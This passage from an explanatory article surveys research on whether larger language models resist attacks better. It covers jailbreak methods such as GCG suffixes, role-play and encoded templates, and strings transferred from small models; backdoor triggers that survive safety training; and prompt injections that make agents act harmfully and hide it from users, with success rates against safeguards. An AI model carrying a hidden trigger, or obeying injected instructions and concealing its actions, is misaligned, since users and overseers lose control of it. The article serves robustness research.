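This comparison counts one attack on a single email, which succeeds at most about 10% of the time. An attacker who must attack each email separately needs about ten attempts per success, so eight successes against the largest model would take as much compute as the defender used. If one string worked on every email, the attacker would have to find it only once, as with the cyclic attack in Go.

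### Exploits the defender does not know about

All of these estimates assume the defender trains against the attack it will face. When Howe and colleagues trained on random strings instead, no model of any size reached Canale's 10% target against GCG. GCG's lowest success rates were between 15% and 35%, depending on the task.

To test the same problem, Canale trained Qwen chatbots with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters to give a fixed hostile reply whenever a prompt contained a secret trigger. He then tried to remove this behaviour with safety training. When half of the training prompts contained the trigger, training on 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every size. When none did, the behaviour survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models, including the two largest.

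The experiment may exaggerate the difficulty, because Canale stored the exploit in a separate set of weights and froze them. Safety training could therefore counteract the exploit but not change it. Even so, knowing the trigger made far more difference than any increase in model size.

### Costly attacks and cheap ones

GCG takes a lot of compute, and size may protect less against attacks that need less compute. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared GCG with two other attacks on Qwen2.5 chatbots, using 200 harmful requests. In one, another language model keeps rewriting the request. The other inserts the request into ready-made templates, such as a role-play or an encoded message. The table gives compute in trillions of arithmetic operations.

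| Attack | Compute to reach 50% success, 0.5 billion parameters | Same, 7 billion | Success within ten steps, 0.5 billion | Same, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20 | 400 | 99% | 73% |
| Rewriting | 15.5 | 38.9 | 99% | 97% |
| Templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 99% | 94% |

Attacking the larger model took 20 times as much compute as attacking the small one with GCG, but less than three times as much with the other two attacks. Most of the 20-fold rise comes from the extra compute needed to run a larger model. The 7-billion-parameter chatbot is about 15 times as large as the small one, so the number of GCG steps rose by only about a third. The totals also include the compute used by a separate model that judges each answer. That model's size stays the same, so the total for attacks that need little compute depends less on the size of the attacked model.

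The success rates don't have this problem and show the same contrast. Within ten steps, GCG failed on about a quarter of the requests to the larger chatbot, while templates failed on only 6%. An attacker who can choose the method therefore loses little when the model gets larger.

Attackers can also save computation by building the exploit on a small model instead of the large one they are targeting. Ehghaghi and colleagues made GCG strings on the chatbot with 0.5 billion parameters and tried them on a newer one with 8 billion, where the strings worked on 15% of requests. Running more steps on the small model soon stopped helping, so this shortcut did not make the larger model easy to attack.

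Training affected robustness as much as size did. For one 8-billion-parameter model, templates succeeded on 50% of requests after the model was trained on example conversations. Two further stages of training, meant to improve its answers, raised this to 67% and then 90%. In another comparison, extra safety training cut the rewriting attack's success from 98% to 75%, but GCG's success rose from 36% to 67%. The safety training had used prompts in natural language, which GCG's strings do not resemble.

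### Computing longer before answering

A language model can also use more compute when it answers. Researchers at OpenAI, including Barak, found that longer reasoning made many attacks on text less successful, but attacks on images still often worked. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this is because extra reasoning helps a model follow its instructions only if the model can still interpret the attacked input. Adversarial training makes this more likely.

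The researchers tested three similar models that answer questions about pictures. One had no adversarial training, one had a little, and one had trained on attacks throughout. They asked about an object's shape, colour or texture while an attacker altered the picture to force a wrong answer. The prompt also described the object correctly and told the model to trust the text if it conflicted with the picture. To make the model compute more, the researchers repeated the description up to five times.

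An attack on the undefended model needed 6.2 steps on average without the description and 7.4 with five repetitions. For the model with the most adversarial training, the number rose from 25.4 to 63.2. The extra compute therefore protected the already robust model much more, though many attacks still succeeded. These attacks could change each pixel by up to 64 brightness levels. With a limit of 16, repetition also helped the lightly trained model.

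In another test, the models reasoned step by step about 200 photographs altered to fool other networks. Reasoning raised the most robust model's accuracy from 62% to 73% and the undefended model's from 38% to 44.5%. McDonald and colleagues counted only the first gain as statistically significant, but the difference between gains of 11 and 6.5 points is small for 200 photographs, so the experiment with repeated descriptions is stronger evidence.

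Size did not substitute for adversarial training in these tests. Without it, a 90-billion-parameter model improved from 27% to 27.5% when it reasoned, and a 72-billion-parameter model from 13% to 18%. Neither gain was significant by the same standard. Both models chose among 1,000 labels instead of 30, so their scores are not comparable with those of the smaller models. A 20-billion-parameter model built for long reasoning gained significantly only after the researchers adversarially trained the part that processes images.

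### Agents that people already use

The largest models now work as agents that read websites and emails and act for their users. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent both do something harmful and hide it from the user.

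Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more robust. Successes accumulated at a nearly constant rate throughout the competition, so the participants were not running out of exploits.

Newer models do better on some tests. Gray Swan, which ran the competition, also has a prompt-injection benchmark. The Decoder reports that the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for its successor, Opus 5, in July 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test it includes.

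It is unclear whether size contributed to this improvement, because Anthropic does not publish the sizes of its models. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi suspects that Opus 5 is smaller than Mythos 5, another Anthropic model. Yet Mythos 5 did slightly worse on the benchmark, at 2.6%. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gives 5.9% for Sonnet 5, from Anthropic's cheaper line, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

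Training is another possible cause, because Gray Swan gives developers the successful attacks on their own models, which they can use to make the next generation more robust. Developers also add safeguards outside the model. The Space Lab reports that in a test of Opus 5 as a browser agent, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time against the model alone. None succeeded in 129 scenarios once Anthropic added programs that check what the model reads and review its risky actions.

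Repeated attempts can still defeat such safeguards. VentureBeat reports that when Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the success rate within 200 attempts was still 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed, even without safeguards.

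These comparisons can't separate the effects of size, training and safeguards, because all three may change from one model to the next. A developer could separate them by giving models of several sizes the same training and attacking each with its safeguards switched off.
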